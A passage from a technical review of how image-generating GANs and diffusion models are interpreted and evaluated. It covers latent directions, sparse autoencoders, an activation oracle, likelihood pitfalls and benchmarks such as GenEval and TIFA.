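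The five rejected names are not clearly mistakes. In one case, people saw mostly sofas and the program reported "ceiling". But the people had looked at 20 pictures, while the program had counted over 1,000, in which ceilings were more common.

The larger gap is in the other 47 units, which people could describe but the segmentation model could not confidently name. One of them responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, but the model had no label for such bars.

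Poor pictures caused a different kind of error. When Bau and colleagues examined an older GAN that made distorted bedrooms, the segmentation model mislabeled parts of them as "sky", "ground" and "building". Leaving out the units associated with the least realistic pictures removed these labels. This remedy requires a way to measure realism, and it means the method works best on generators that already make good pictures.

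### Directions in the latent vector

A list of 512 unlabeled random numbers becomes more useful for controlling an image generator if researchers can find a direction in which changing the numbers makes a room brighter or a face smile. Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, describes two ways to find such directions, both of which he helped develop. HiGAN relies on classifiers, while SeFa uses only the generator's weights.

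HiGAN generates thousands of pictures and runs existing classifiers on them to label attributes such as the lighting. It then goes back to the latent vectors. For each attribute $a$, it fits a flat boundary between the vectors whose pictures have the attribute and those whose pictures lack it. The direction $n_a$ at right angles to the boundary is the shortest way across, so adding it to a latent vector should add the attribute. A boundary may separate the vectors without having this effect, so HiGAN tests each direction on $K$ pictures:

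$$\Delta a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(F(G(z_k + n_a)) - F(G(z_k)),\; 0\big)$$

$F$ is the classifier's score for the attribute. Researchers rank about a hundred candidate directions by $\Delta a$ and keep the reliable ones. The formula counts any fall in the score as zero. If the changes in three pictures are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, it gives 0.2, while the ordinary average is 0.1. A direction that raises the score in some pictures and lowers it in others can therefore still rank fairly high.

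HiGAN uses the same classifier to label the pictures and to measure whether the direction works. If the classifier's daylight score depended partly on overall brightness, HiGAN might find a direction that only brightens the picture, and the test would still count it as a direction for daylight.

SeFa avoids this problem by not looking at pictures at all. In the GANs it was designed for, the first step multiplies the latent vector by a matrix of weights $A$ and adds a constant. Moving the latent vector by an amount $\alpha$ in the direction $n$ therefore changes the result by $\alpha A n$, whatever the starting point. SeFa looks for the directions that $A$ stretches most:

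$$\max_{\lVert n \rVert = 1} \lVert A n \rVert^2$$

The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of $A^{T}A$, which a program can compute directly from the weights. For example, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

triples the length of a vector that points along $(1, 1)$ and leaves the length of one along $(1, -1)$ unchanged. SeFa would pick $(1, 1)$ first, which means changing both latent numbers together.

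The method also accounts for the arbitrary division of the latent vector into separate numbers. If an engineer rotates the latent vector before it enters the generator, $A$ becomes $AQ$ and the eigenvectors rotate to match, so SeFa produces the same changes in the pictures.

A person still has to watch the pictures change and name each direction, as with InfoGAN's codes. Zhou lists naming and evaluating the directions among the open problems of methods without labels, and says that methods with classifiers give the best edits when suitable classifiers exist. SeFa ranks directions by numbers inside the network, so a direction that changes the activity greatly may not be the one that matters most to a viewer.

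StyleCLIP lets users describe a change to an image in their own words. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to measure how well a text fits an image. StyleCLIP searches for a latent vector whose image fits the user's text while staying close to the original. Users no longer have to choose from a fixed list of attributes, but the search depends on what CLIP has learned about images and words.

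### Attention maps in diffusion models

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) write in *TIDE* that interpretability research on diffusion models is still well behind research on GANs. They attribute the gap largely to the many noise levels at which the same network works. However, the most widely used diffusion models take words as part of their input, which gives them one advantage over the early GANs.

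The cross-attention layers calculate a weight for every pair of image region and prompt word:

$$\text{output} = A\,Y V, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQ\,(YK)^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$X$ holds the image regions, $Y$ holds the words, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the lists being compared. Each row of $A$ shows how one region's attention is divided among the words. In 2022 Tang and colleagues introduced DAAM, which enlarges these weights to the size of the picture and adds them up over layers and steps to make a heatmap for each word. For "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" should be bright on the dog. DAAM needs no second network to draw the map, because the generator computes the weights anyway.

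A bright area can also mislead because the map leaves out part of the formula. The layer multiplies the weights by $YV$, the content that each word supplies, but the map shows only the weights. Suppose that in one region, "a" has a weight of 0.7 and "dog" has a weight of 0.3, and the sizes of their content are 0.1 and 2. Their contributions are then 0.07 and 0.6, so "dog" matters far more although its map is darker there. The text encoder can also mix information between words before they reach the image. In a prompt such as "a penguin with green hat", the numbers for "hat" may already contain some of "green".

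Adding up the steps may hide a change over time. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) estimated how much each component of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contributed to attributes such as drawing style and saturation. The attention heads' contribution through words shrank at later steps. They suggest this may be because the unfinished image is by then clear enough to guide the network without much help from the prompt.

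### Semantic directions in diffusion models

In 2023 Kwon, Jeong and Uh found that diffusion models have usable directions too. During sampling, they shifted the activity of the bottleneck, the layer of the denoising network with the coarsest grid. A single direction, such as one for smiling, had a consistent effect across steps and images. To find a direction for a given word, they used CLIP to measure whether the picture was changing as intended, so a recognition model again supplied the target score.

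Later researchers have tried shifting the activity in many other places and ways. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) collect several of these methods in a toolkit, *DreamReader*. They argue that tools for diffusion models are fragmented because each was built for one component of a larger system. *DreamReader* lets a researcher choose a component and a step, then disable the component and measure the effect, shift its activity, or copy activity from another model.

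Prakash and colleagues trained small add-ons to put glasses on people and characters, using about 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without glasses. They trained separate add-ons for the early, middle and late blocks of the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The early-block add-on worked for Simba, the lion from *The Lion King*, and the late-block add-on worked best for the pirate Jack Sparrow. Some other prompts remained difficult. The same edit may therefore need to be made in different parts of the network for different pictures, which is weaker consistency than Kwon and colleagues reported.

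CLIP automatically scored how well these pictures fitted the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow". For the most successful one, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.25, the lowest of the three versions. The prompt didn't mention spectacles, so the score didn't measure whether they appeared.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can match units to objects only if the units specialise, and many do not. A network may represent more patterns than it has units, and then each unit responds to several of them. For example, a layer with two units might represent fur with the activity $(1, 0)$, grass with $(0, 1)$ and water with $(0.7, 0.7)$. The first unit is active for both fur and water, so neither name fits it. The three patterns are still easy to tell apart because their activities point in different directions.

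A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. It rewrites the activity of a layer as a long list of numbers, called features, of which only a few may differ from zero, and then tries to restore the original activity from them. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, use a common version:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

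The original activity is $a$, the features are $z$, and the restored activity is $\hat{a}$. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ are learned. TopK keeps the $k$ largest features and sets the others to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$. With $k = 1$ and three features, the autoencoder could describe fur, grass and water with one feature each. Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) interpreted one for the image generator FLUX.1 that had about 64,000 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

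Training needs no labels and no recognition model. In 2025, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi reported in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* that the positions of active features predict the final layout of a scene surprisingly well before the first denoising step is complete. Changing features in the early steps could alter the layout. In the middle steps it could still alter the style but not the layout, and in the last steps it altered only small details of texture. These results agree with the common view that diffusion models work from coarse to fine, and they are stronger evidence than a correlation because they come from interventions.

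An ordinary sparse autoencoder ignores the step at which the activity was recorded. Huang and colleagues first scale and shift the activity by amounts that depend on the step. In their tests on the PixArt generator, the autoencoder then trained faster and reconstructed the activity slightly more accurately. They found features for shadows, windows and beaks by choosing each concept, collecting 1,000 images that contained it, and looking for features those images shared. This method can show that a network represents a concept the researchers chose, but it cannot reveal concepts they did not think to look for.

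The alternative is to start with a feature and work out what it means. A person can look at the images that activate a feature most, but 64,000 features are too many to check by hand. Shabalin and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash describe what a feature's top images had in common. They then tested the description by asking the model whether it matched individual images, shown one at a time. Features from the autoencoder scored higher on this test than ordinary units.

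However, the score does not distinguish between kinds of feature. A rival method that builds its features from examples scored about as high as the autoencoder, because both produced features that were easy to describe. When Shabalin and colleagues looked at the images themselves, they found that the rival's features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, and the autoencoder's, objects such as hats and faces. They also warn that the language model might favour simple properties such as colour.

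Changing a feature did not always change the picture the way the feature's description suggested. A feature for anime style worked on the prompt "A cartoon" but not on a prompt like "A person". Shabalin and colleagues infer that a feature may only work on images that already resemble its description.

Kim and colleagues tried using a different language model, GPT-4o, to judge how specific the features were in different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It rated 47% of features in one late layer as fine-grained, such as those for single breeds of dog or cat, compared with 25% in the bottleneck. Its answers were noisy and very sensitive to the wording of the instructions, so the researchers relied mainly on human labels, which were available because the images were photographs from labelled collections.

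### The Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle

A person still has to translate features and directions from numbers into words. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to do this for any question. Their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle receives the activity inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at one denoising step and a question such as "What color is the hat?", then writes an answer about the finished picture. It does not receive the picture or the prompt.

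To make training data, Yamamoto and colleagues generated 500,000 pictures, each from a different prompt, and saved the activity of three blocks of the network. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, used each prompt and picture to write questions with answers. Some questions were about details in the prompt, and others were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of the letter in a picture made from "capital letter a". They discarded questions whose answers GPT-5.6 Luna could confidently guess from the wording alone, which left about 2.5 million.

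The activity in one block consists of 1,024 positions with 1,536 numbers each, too much to feed directly to the language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A small convolutional network condenses it to 64 positions, which take the place of words at the start of the question. Training adjusts this network and an add-on to the language model. Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 steps, and each took about nine days on one graphics processor.

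At step 6 the picture is still blurred. For comparison, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the best estimate of the finished picture available at that step to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They also tested the oracle with no activity and with activity from the wrong picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge.

| Source of the answers at step 6 | Details in the prompt | Details the prompt left open |
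|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activity | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Oracle with activity from another picture | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model with the blurred picture | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle with the right activity | 55.3 | 66.6 |

More than a third of the open details could be guessed, as the first row shows, partly because the filter for those questions was looser. Compared with guessing, the vision-language model gained less than 8 points from the blurred picture, while the oracle gained about 31 from the activity. The prompt alone does not explain the oracle's gain, because a language model that received the prompt also did worse than the oracle on the open details.

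The oracle could already read layout, lighting and viewpoint at step 6, and its accuracy on them improved little afterwards, while its accuracy on colours, clothing and textures improved much more. This matches the order that Tinaz and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. A wrong answer could mean either that the information is not there yet or that the oracle cannot read it.

#### Steering with the oracle

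The oracle also provides a target score in plain language. To make pictures look like pencil sketches, Yamamoto and colleagues ask "What medium is the image made in?" and compare how probable the oracle finds the answers "Pencil" and "Photography":

$$\ell(\text{Pencil}) - \ell(\text{Photography})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log probability per token. The difference resembles the one that Wang and colleagues used for "Mary" and "John". Gradients run from it back into the generator, and training adjusts an add-on to the generator until the oracle prefers "Pencil".

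Yamamoto and colleagues compared this method with two baselines. One used the same training but took its answers from the vision-language model and the blurred picture. The other, Concept Sliders, trains an add-on from pairs of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". Each score is the share of pictures with the wanted attribute, averaged over eight attributes. A method could score well by replacing the whole scene, so they limited how much the picture could change, as measured by DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two images look to people.

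| Largest average change allowed | Vision-language model | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

The oracle's lead over Concept Sliders is large when only small changes are allowed, but shrinks to about 5 points at the loosest limit. With 32 prompts for each attribute, that gap is about 14 pictures out of 256. Yamamoto and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same 32 prompts they used to score it, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high. The oracle did worst on minimal compositions, where both baselines beat it at the tightest limit.

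Researchers can trace the same kind of difference to parts of the generator. Yamamoto and colleagues used integrated gradients to score 1,375 components, then swapped the highest-scoring ones between two generations, such as an oil painting and a watercolour. Swapping the top four changed the attribute in 56% of cases on average, compared with 33% for components chosen through the vision-language model and 8% for random ones. Integrated gradients, a tool from classifier research, worked on a diffusion model once a language model had supplied a score to explain. The method also avoided the long chain of later steps, because the oracle works directly on the activity at step 6.

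#### The language model as judge

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the training questions and reference answers, graded the oracle's answers in the main experiments, and judged whether steering and swapping had worked. If GPT-5.6 Luna tends to mistake ink drawings for pencil sketches, the oracle can learn the same mistake and be marked correct for it.

Yamamoto and colleagues addressed part of this problem by repeating the reading test at step 6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge. The two judges agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers. This shows that the grading does not depend on one model's response to wording. But the judges don't see the pictures. They compare each answer with a reference answer written by GPT-5.6 Luna, so their agreement can't show whether the references describe the pictures correctly. Yamamoto and colleagues did not use the second judge for the steering tests, and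 they acknowledge that they did not check any of the judgements against people's.

### When a reader's errors matter

Every tool used to interpret a generator can report only a limited set of properties. The segmentation model had no label for letterbox bars, and HiGAN can find only attributes for which someone has a classifier. Language models can name far more properties, but researchers still have to ask about a property to test the oracle on it. If a tool doesn't find a property, the generator may not represent it, or the tool may have no way to report it.

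If a segmentation model misses the same fraction of tree pixels in every picture, the error cancels out of the average causal effect. Suppose it misses a fifth of them. The shares of 25%, 2% and 10% in the earlier example become 20%, 1.6% and 8%, and the effect is still $(0.20 - 0.016)/0.08 = 2.3$. The error doesn't cancel out if it depends on the intervention. If ablation leaves faint, misshapen trees that the model no longer recognises at all, the effect rises to $0.20/0.08 = 2.5$, and the trees seem to have vanished completely. Interventions often produce odd pictures, so errors that depend on the intervention are likely in the experiments where accuracy matters most.

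Optimising a generator against a reader makes the problem worse, because training can exploit any weakness in the reader. In the minimal-composition test by Yamamoto and colleagues, steering with the vision-language model did not simplify a scene but replaced it with a close-up of a glowing display. Human ratings offer some protection, and Bau and colleagues used them to check their unit names and repaired pictures. The Activation Oracle has had no comparable check, so its advantage over the baselines is more convincing than its absolute scores.

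### Methods that need no outside reader

SeFa and sparse autoencoders find their directions without a recognition model but need one, or a person, to name them. A generator whose design makes its own calculations easier to read could avoid this, at least for questions about the prompt. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, built one by changing the basic operation of a diffusion model. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos neuron also multiplies the result by a measure of how closely the input $x$ and the weights $w$ point in the same direction:

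$$f(x) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat{w}^{T} x$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. With $B = 2$, an input of length 1 that points in the same direction as the weights gives an output of 1, and one at 60 degrees gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ instead of the usual 0.5. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the inputs they respond to. If the network has no added constants, its output for an input $x$ is exactly $W(x)\,x$, where $W(x)$ is a single table of weights that depends on $x$. Researchers first developed these networks mainly for recognition tasks.

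In the generator, $x$ is the list of prompt words in numerical form. Bernold and colleagues divide the picture among the words by adding up each word's contribution over all pixels and colours:

$$S_i = \frac{\big|\sum_{h,w,c} W(x)_i\, x_i\big|}{\sum_j \big|\sum_{h,w,c} W(x)_j\, x_j\big|}$$

The indices $h$, $w$ and $c$ run over the picture's height, width and colour channels. To keep this sum from measuring brightness, the model stores six numbers per pixel, which are the red, green and blue values and one minus each of them. These add up to 3 for any colour, so dark and light pixels count equally. One backward pass gives the scores of all the words.

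For a prompt that included a shark, the model drew none, and the word "shark" received 0.18% of the total. A user could notice the failure from this number without using CLIP or a language model to check the picture for a shark. Over the training prompts, "flamingo" averaged 27.8% and "a" 3.0%, which is the order most people would expect. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because a word can strongly influence the picture and the result could still be a badly drawn shark or a different animal.

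These explanations can also be checked without a judge, because the word contributions should add up to the picture. In Bernold and colleagues' example, the raw sum was noticeably too dark. After they rescaled it using the redundant colour values, the mean squared error was 0.0045, a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range. The match is not exact because the noisy image and the step number also enter the network and act like added constants.

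Bernold and colleagues found that the version of the model whose words are easiest to separate made worse pictures than one that used CLIP's processed text, and they name image quality as the main thing to improve. The model works at 64 × 64 pixels and learned from 100,000 images, mostly of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins.

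## What can and cannot be correct about a generated image

When Bernold and colleagues' model left out the shark, anyone who had read the prompt could tell that the picture was wrong. If the model had drawn a shark, nobody could have said whether it was the right one, because the prompt didn't specify its exact size, pose or position. A reader can use a prompt to rule out some pictures, but not to identify a single correct one.

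### Comparing a picture with a reference

Suppose "a dog on a beach" left only twenty either-or choices open, such as whether the dog faces left or right and whether the sky is clear. These would allow $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 different valid pictures. The ImageNet challenge had a milder version of this problem when a photograph showed both a strawberry and an apple, and solved it by letting each program give five answers, but no practical number of reference photographs would cover a million valid pictures.

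Giving partial credit for closeness to a reference doesn't help either. Take one pixel that is black (0) in half of the valid pictures and white (1) in the other half. If the generator predicts the value $c$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-x)^2\big] = \tfrac12 c^2 + \tfrac12 (1-c)^2 = \tfrac14 + \big(c-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

If a pixel is black in half of the valid pictures and white in the rest, predicting either colour gives an expected squared error of 0.5. Predicting grey ($c = 0.5$) gives 0.25, although no valid picture has a grey pixel there. For a whole picture, the prediction with the smallest expected error is the average of all the valid pictures. If the dog faces left in half of them and right in the rest, the average is a smudge with a faint head at each end. This blurred picture has a lower expected squared error than the pictures a user would accept.

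Diffusion models produce sharp pictures even though they learn by minimising a squared error. The grey-pixel effect does occur in them, which is why the best estimate of the finished picture was still blurred at step 6 in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment. But the sampling program moves only part of the way towards each estimate before the network makes a new one. Each move rules out some of the valid pictures, and by the last steps the remaining ones are so alike that their average is sharp.

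Pixel distance can also be large between two slightly shifted copies of the same picture. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, cropped a 28 × 28 pixel section from each of 50,000 small photographs. They then shifted the crop by one to four pixels and searched for the original crop closest to each shifted one. In one example, a two-pixel shift made a different photograph the closest match, although the picture looked almost the same.

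Real photographs can score worse on such measures than generated ones. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (Çağlar and Temizel, 2026) compared several collections of satellite images with real ones of Türkiye. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is a squared error on a logarithmic scale where higher means closer. A GAN's images scored 18.7 and real images of the same country scored 13.8, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 12% and 20% of the brightness range. The GAN had an advantage because each of its images was generated from a land-cover map and could be compared with the real image of the same place, while the real images had no such counterparts. Images generated from a text prompt have no such counterparts either, so they would lack the same advantage.

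### Likelihood

Likelihood can be used to evaluate a generator without a reference for each picture. Some generators can calculate the probability they assign to any image. An evaluator averages the logarithms of these probabilities over real photographs that were not used in training. A generator scores well if it spreads its probability over everything real photographs might show.

For the black-or-white pixel, a model that gives each value a probability of ½ has an average log-likelihood of ln ½, or about −0.69. A model that always predicts grey gives both real values a probability of zero, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity. The first model therefore scores better on likelihood, while the grey model scores better on squared error. The negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the average number of bits needed to store an image without loss if the compression program uses the model's probabilities,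 so the pixel takes one bit with the first model.

The calculation needs care when a model treats brightness as continuous, because image files store only 256 levels. A model could place a narrow spike of probability on each level. With spikes 0.001 wide, the density at each level is 1/(256 × 0.001), or about 3.9, and making the spikes a thousand times narrower raises it to about 3,900. The log-likelihood can therefore rise without limit while the model learns nothing about photographs. Theis and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add a random fraction between 0 and 1 to every stored value before scoring. The data then fill the gaps between levels, so narrow spikes no longer raise the score.

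#### Noise with a high likelihood

Even a correct likelihood says little about how the pictures look. Theis and colleagues give an argument that van den Oord and Dambre had published earlier. Take a model $p$ with an excellent likelihood and a model $q$ that produces only noise, and build a generator that uses $q$ 99% of the time:

$$\ln\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\ge\; \ln\big[0.01\,p(x)\big] = \ln p(x) - \ln 100$$

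Suppose a generator draws from an image model 1 time in 100 and produces noise the other 99 times. The noise term can only add to the probability this mixture assigns to an image, so its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, below the original model's (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so that is at most about 0.0015 nats per value. Different models' log-likelihoods for images of this size can differ by thousands of nats, so the mixture can still rank above a generator that makes a decent picture every time.

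A generator that stores its training photographs and returns them with a little noise has the opposite problem. Its pictures look perfect, but it assigns almost no probability to a photograph it hasn't stored. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a new 32 × 32 photograph differs from the nearest stored one by 0.1 in every value. The new photograph's log-likelihood is then about −142,000 nats. Under a model that assigns equal probability to every possible image, and so produces only noise, its log-likelihood is 0.

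Theis and colleagues then combine the two cases. If the generator returns stored photographs 99% of the time and uses $p$ for the rest, its pictures are almost always convincing, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.6 nats lower than that of $p$. They conclude that likelihood and how the samples look are largely independent.

Nobody would release a generator that makes 99% noise, and among similar models, high likelihood and convincing images may well go together. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which models with a higher likelihood also made images that fooled people more often. But the images were small patches, and all the models were trained with the same objective. The argument from mixtures matters most when a researcher compares generators of different types.

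Likelihood can still be the right measure for other purposes. If the 99% mixture has to fill in the missing half of a photograph, the visible half is enough to show which component applies. The weight of the good component is

$$\alpha = \sigma\big(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns large positive numbers into values near 1, and $x$ is the visible half. If $p$ fits that half better than $q$ by 1,000 nats, the noise has practically no influence on the result.

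#### Estimating a likelihood from samples

GANs cannot calculate these probabilities, so researchers in the mid-2010s estimated them with a method called a Parzen window. They generated perhaps 10,000 images, placed a small bell curve on each, and treated the sum of the curves as the generator's probability distribution. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) describes this as the best method available for such models, though it performs poorly on data with many dimensions.

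Theis and colleagues tested this substitute on handwritten digits. Real digits should have scored highest, but they scored 243 nats, while a GAN scored 225 and a simple model based on k-means scored 313. K-means sorts images into groups and represents each group by its average. Averages lie close to many images at once, so the estimate has a weakness similar to that of squared error. Theis and colleagues advise against using the estimate.

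### Four kinds of quality

Generated images can be good in several ways that do not imply each other. Fidelity is how realistic a single image looks. Diversity is how much of the variety of real images a generator covers, so nobody can judge it from one image. Prompt faithfulness is how closely an image matches its prompt, and appeal is how much people like the image.

| Property | A generator that has it and little else |
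|---|---|
| Fidelity | returns the same flawless photograph of a dog for every prompt |
| Diversity | draws every kind of scene, with most objects distorted |
| Prompt faithfulness | draws the right objects as crude shapes in the right places |
| Appeal | turns every prompt into a golden sunset |

Fidelity and diversity trade off against each other when a generator is too simple for its data. Theis and colleagues fitted a model that can represent only one round cluster to data with several clusters. Training for likelihood spread the model across all the clusters and the empty space between them. Two other objectives, one of them related to GAN training, produced a model that fitted one cluster well and left out the rest. If the clusters were cats and dogs, the likelihood-trained model would sometimes draw an animal that is neither, while the other would draw only good cats. A person looking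 at samples would prefer the good cats and might never notice that the dogs are missing. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) also makes the point that good-looking samples are a poor guide to variety.

Faithfulness to a prompt can conflict with fidelity to real photographs. For example, a recent test includes the prompt "A green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Hardly any photograph shows this, so a faithful picture has to depart from what real photographs look like.

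Çağlar and Temizel found a similar conflict with images generated from land-cover maps instead of prompts. In a study with 88 participants, people looked at a real satellite image and its map, then chose among images that three generators had made from the map. They chose a version of Stable Diffusion most often, though the choices were fairly evenly spread (39%, 33% and 28%). When people rated single images for realism without the map, the same generator scored 2.5 out of 5, the lowest of all the collections, and the generator chosen least often scored 3.0. The choices don't measure faithfulness alone, because participants were asked to consider realism as well as the match to the map.

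The study also shows that looking real differs from being real. Images from another GAN averaged 3.43 for realism, above two of the four real collections, which averaged 3.32 and 3.09. *DREAM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for deepfakes, videos in which a program has swapped one face for another. Whoever made the collection knows whether a video is a deepfake, but how real it looks is an average of opinions, about 92 per video in this dataset. Heavy compression can make a genuine video look fake. Knowing an image's origin doesn't help grade a generator, since all its images have the same origin.

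One system can follow prompts more faithfully than another but make less appealing images. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a test with very demanding prompts, compared ordinary image generators with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that wrote a program to draw each picture. GPT-6 Astra met all the hard requirements in 40.5% of the tasks that could be scored, compared with 14.9% for the image generator GPT-Image-2.5. But GPT-6 Astra's drawings were rated 4.6 out of 10 for looks, and GPT-Image-2.5's pictures 5.5. Another language model gave these ratings, so they are at best an estimate of what people would say. Some automatic ratings of appeal don't measure faithfulness at all, such as those from a widely used aesthetic predictor described in *ReNO* (2024), which takes in the image but not the prompt.

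### Checking objects with a detector

Of the four, prompt faithfulness comes closest to having a ground truth. A picture of two dogs should contain two dogs, even though nobody can say in advance what it should look like. A program that recognises dogs can therefore check any picture for two dogs, including a picture nobody expected.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a test built on this principle. Its 553 prompts are made from templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", with objects taken from COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 kinds of everyday object. The six tasks are to generate one object, two different objects, two to four objects of one kind, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given arrangement, or two objects in different colours.

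A detector trained on COCO finds the objects in each generated picture. For most tasks, the program accepts any detection with a confidence above 0.3. For counting, it requires 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many low-confidence boxes when a picture contains several objects of one kind. To check an arrangement, the program compares the centres of the boxes and accepts "left of" only if they are far enough apart relative to the size of the boxes.

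The program checks colours with another network, CLIP. For "a photo of a red apple and a green bench", it cuts out the apple, paints its surroundings grey, and uses CLIP to find which of several captions, such as "a photo of a red apple" or "a photo of a green apple", fits best. It does the same with the bench. The picture passes only if both objects are present in the right colours. A model's overall score is the average of its pass rates on the six tasks.

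Ghosh and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,200 images, a third from the web and the rest generated. GenEval's judgements matched people's 83% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, which gives a single number for how well the whole image fits the whole prompt, reached 80% on all images and 87% on the unanimous ones, even with the best pass mark chosen for each task. The gap between GenEval and CLIPScore was widest in counting, at 22 percentage points.

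The program's mistakes have recognisable causes. If an object has holes, the background seen through them can change the colour that CLIP assigns to it. The detector may put several overlapping objects of one kind in a single box, and it performs poorly on clip art because it was trained on photographs.

#### Why GenEval scores drifted away from human scores

In 2023, the best model in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison passed 61% of the test. By late 2025, newer models did so well that the detector's errors made up a large part of their remaining failures. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of GenEval pictures from eight models, with three people marking each picture.

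| Model | GenEval's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash Image below Bagel and Qwen-Image, but people rank it first. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap between GenEval's scores and human judgment benchmark drift. Generated pictures have changed since 2023, but GenEval still scores them with the same detector and CLIP model. For example, when a suitcase is under a table, their bounding boxes overlap heavily, so GenEval's position rule is likely to reject a correct picture.

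The close match for Stable Diffusion 2.1 may partly be luck. Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval disagreed with people on about one image in six, and that model made a third of the images in their study. For its overall score to be within 2.4 points of people's, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections must have largely cancelled out. Better generators make few bad images for GenEval to accept by mistake, so most of the remaining errors are wrong rejections.

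The test has also become too easy. Many systems now use a language model to expand the prompt before they generate an image, and with this help Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 96.7% when people judged its images. *RAISE* (2026) reports that a method that checks its images with vision tools and tries again scored 94% when judged by GenEval's own program. Such a method may partly select images that suit the tools. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) warns that developers can tune their models to a fixed set of prompts, so it generates new prompts for every evaluation.

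Detectors are still useful for grading generated images. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests prompts with negation, which may require an object to be absent, and uses a detector to check the images. On 600 images labelled by people, the detector agreed with the labels about as well as vision-language models that needed 2.7 to 11.6 times as much memory. Those models took 0.49 to 3.29 seconds per image, compared with 0.78 for the detector.

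### Questions for a vision-language model

A detector trained on COCO can't check whether a pig is jumping. *TIFA* (2023) covers a wider range of prompts by having a language model turn each prompt into questions with expected answers, which a second model then answers by looking at the picture. The score is the share of matching answers:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{a}_i = a_i\big]$$

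Here $a_i$ is the expected answer and $\hat{a}_i$ is the answer from the picture. *TIFA* includes about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. For "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", the questions might be whether there are pigs, how many there are, what colour they are, whether there is a sheep, and whether the pigs are jumping over it. A picture that shows two pigs but is otherwise correct scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8, although it isn't what the user asked for.

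VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the whole prompt into one question and uses the model's probability for the answer "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P\big(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image, “Does this image show \{prompt\}?”}\big)$$

The probability can indicate doubt, unlike TIFA's right-or-wrong marks. But a developer can't tell from a low probability whether the colour or the number is wrong.

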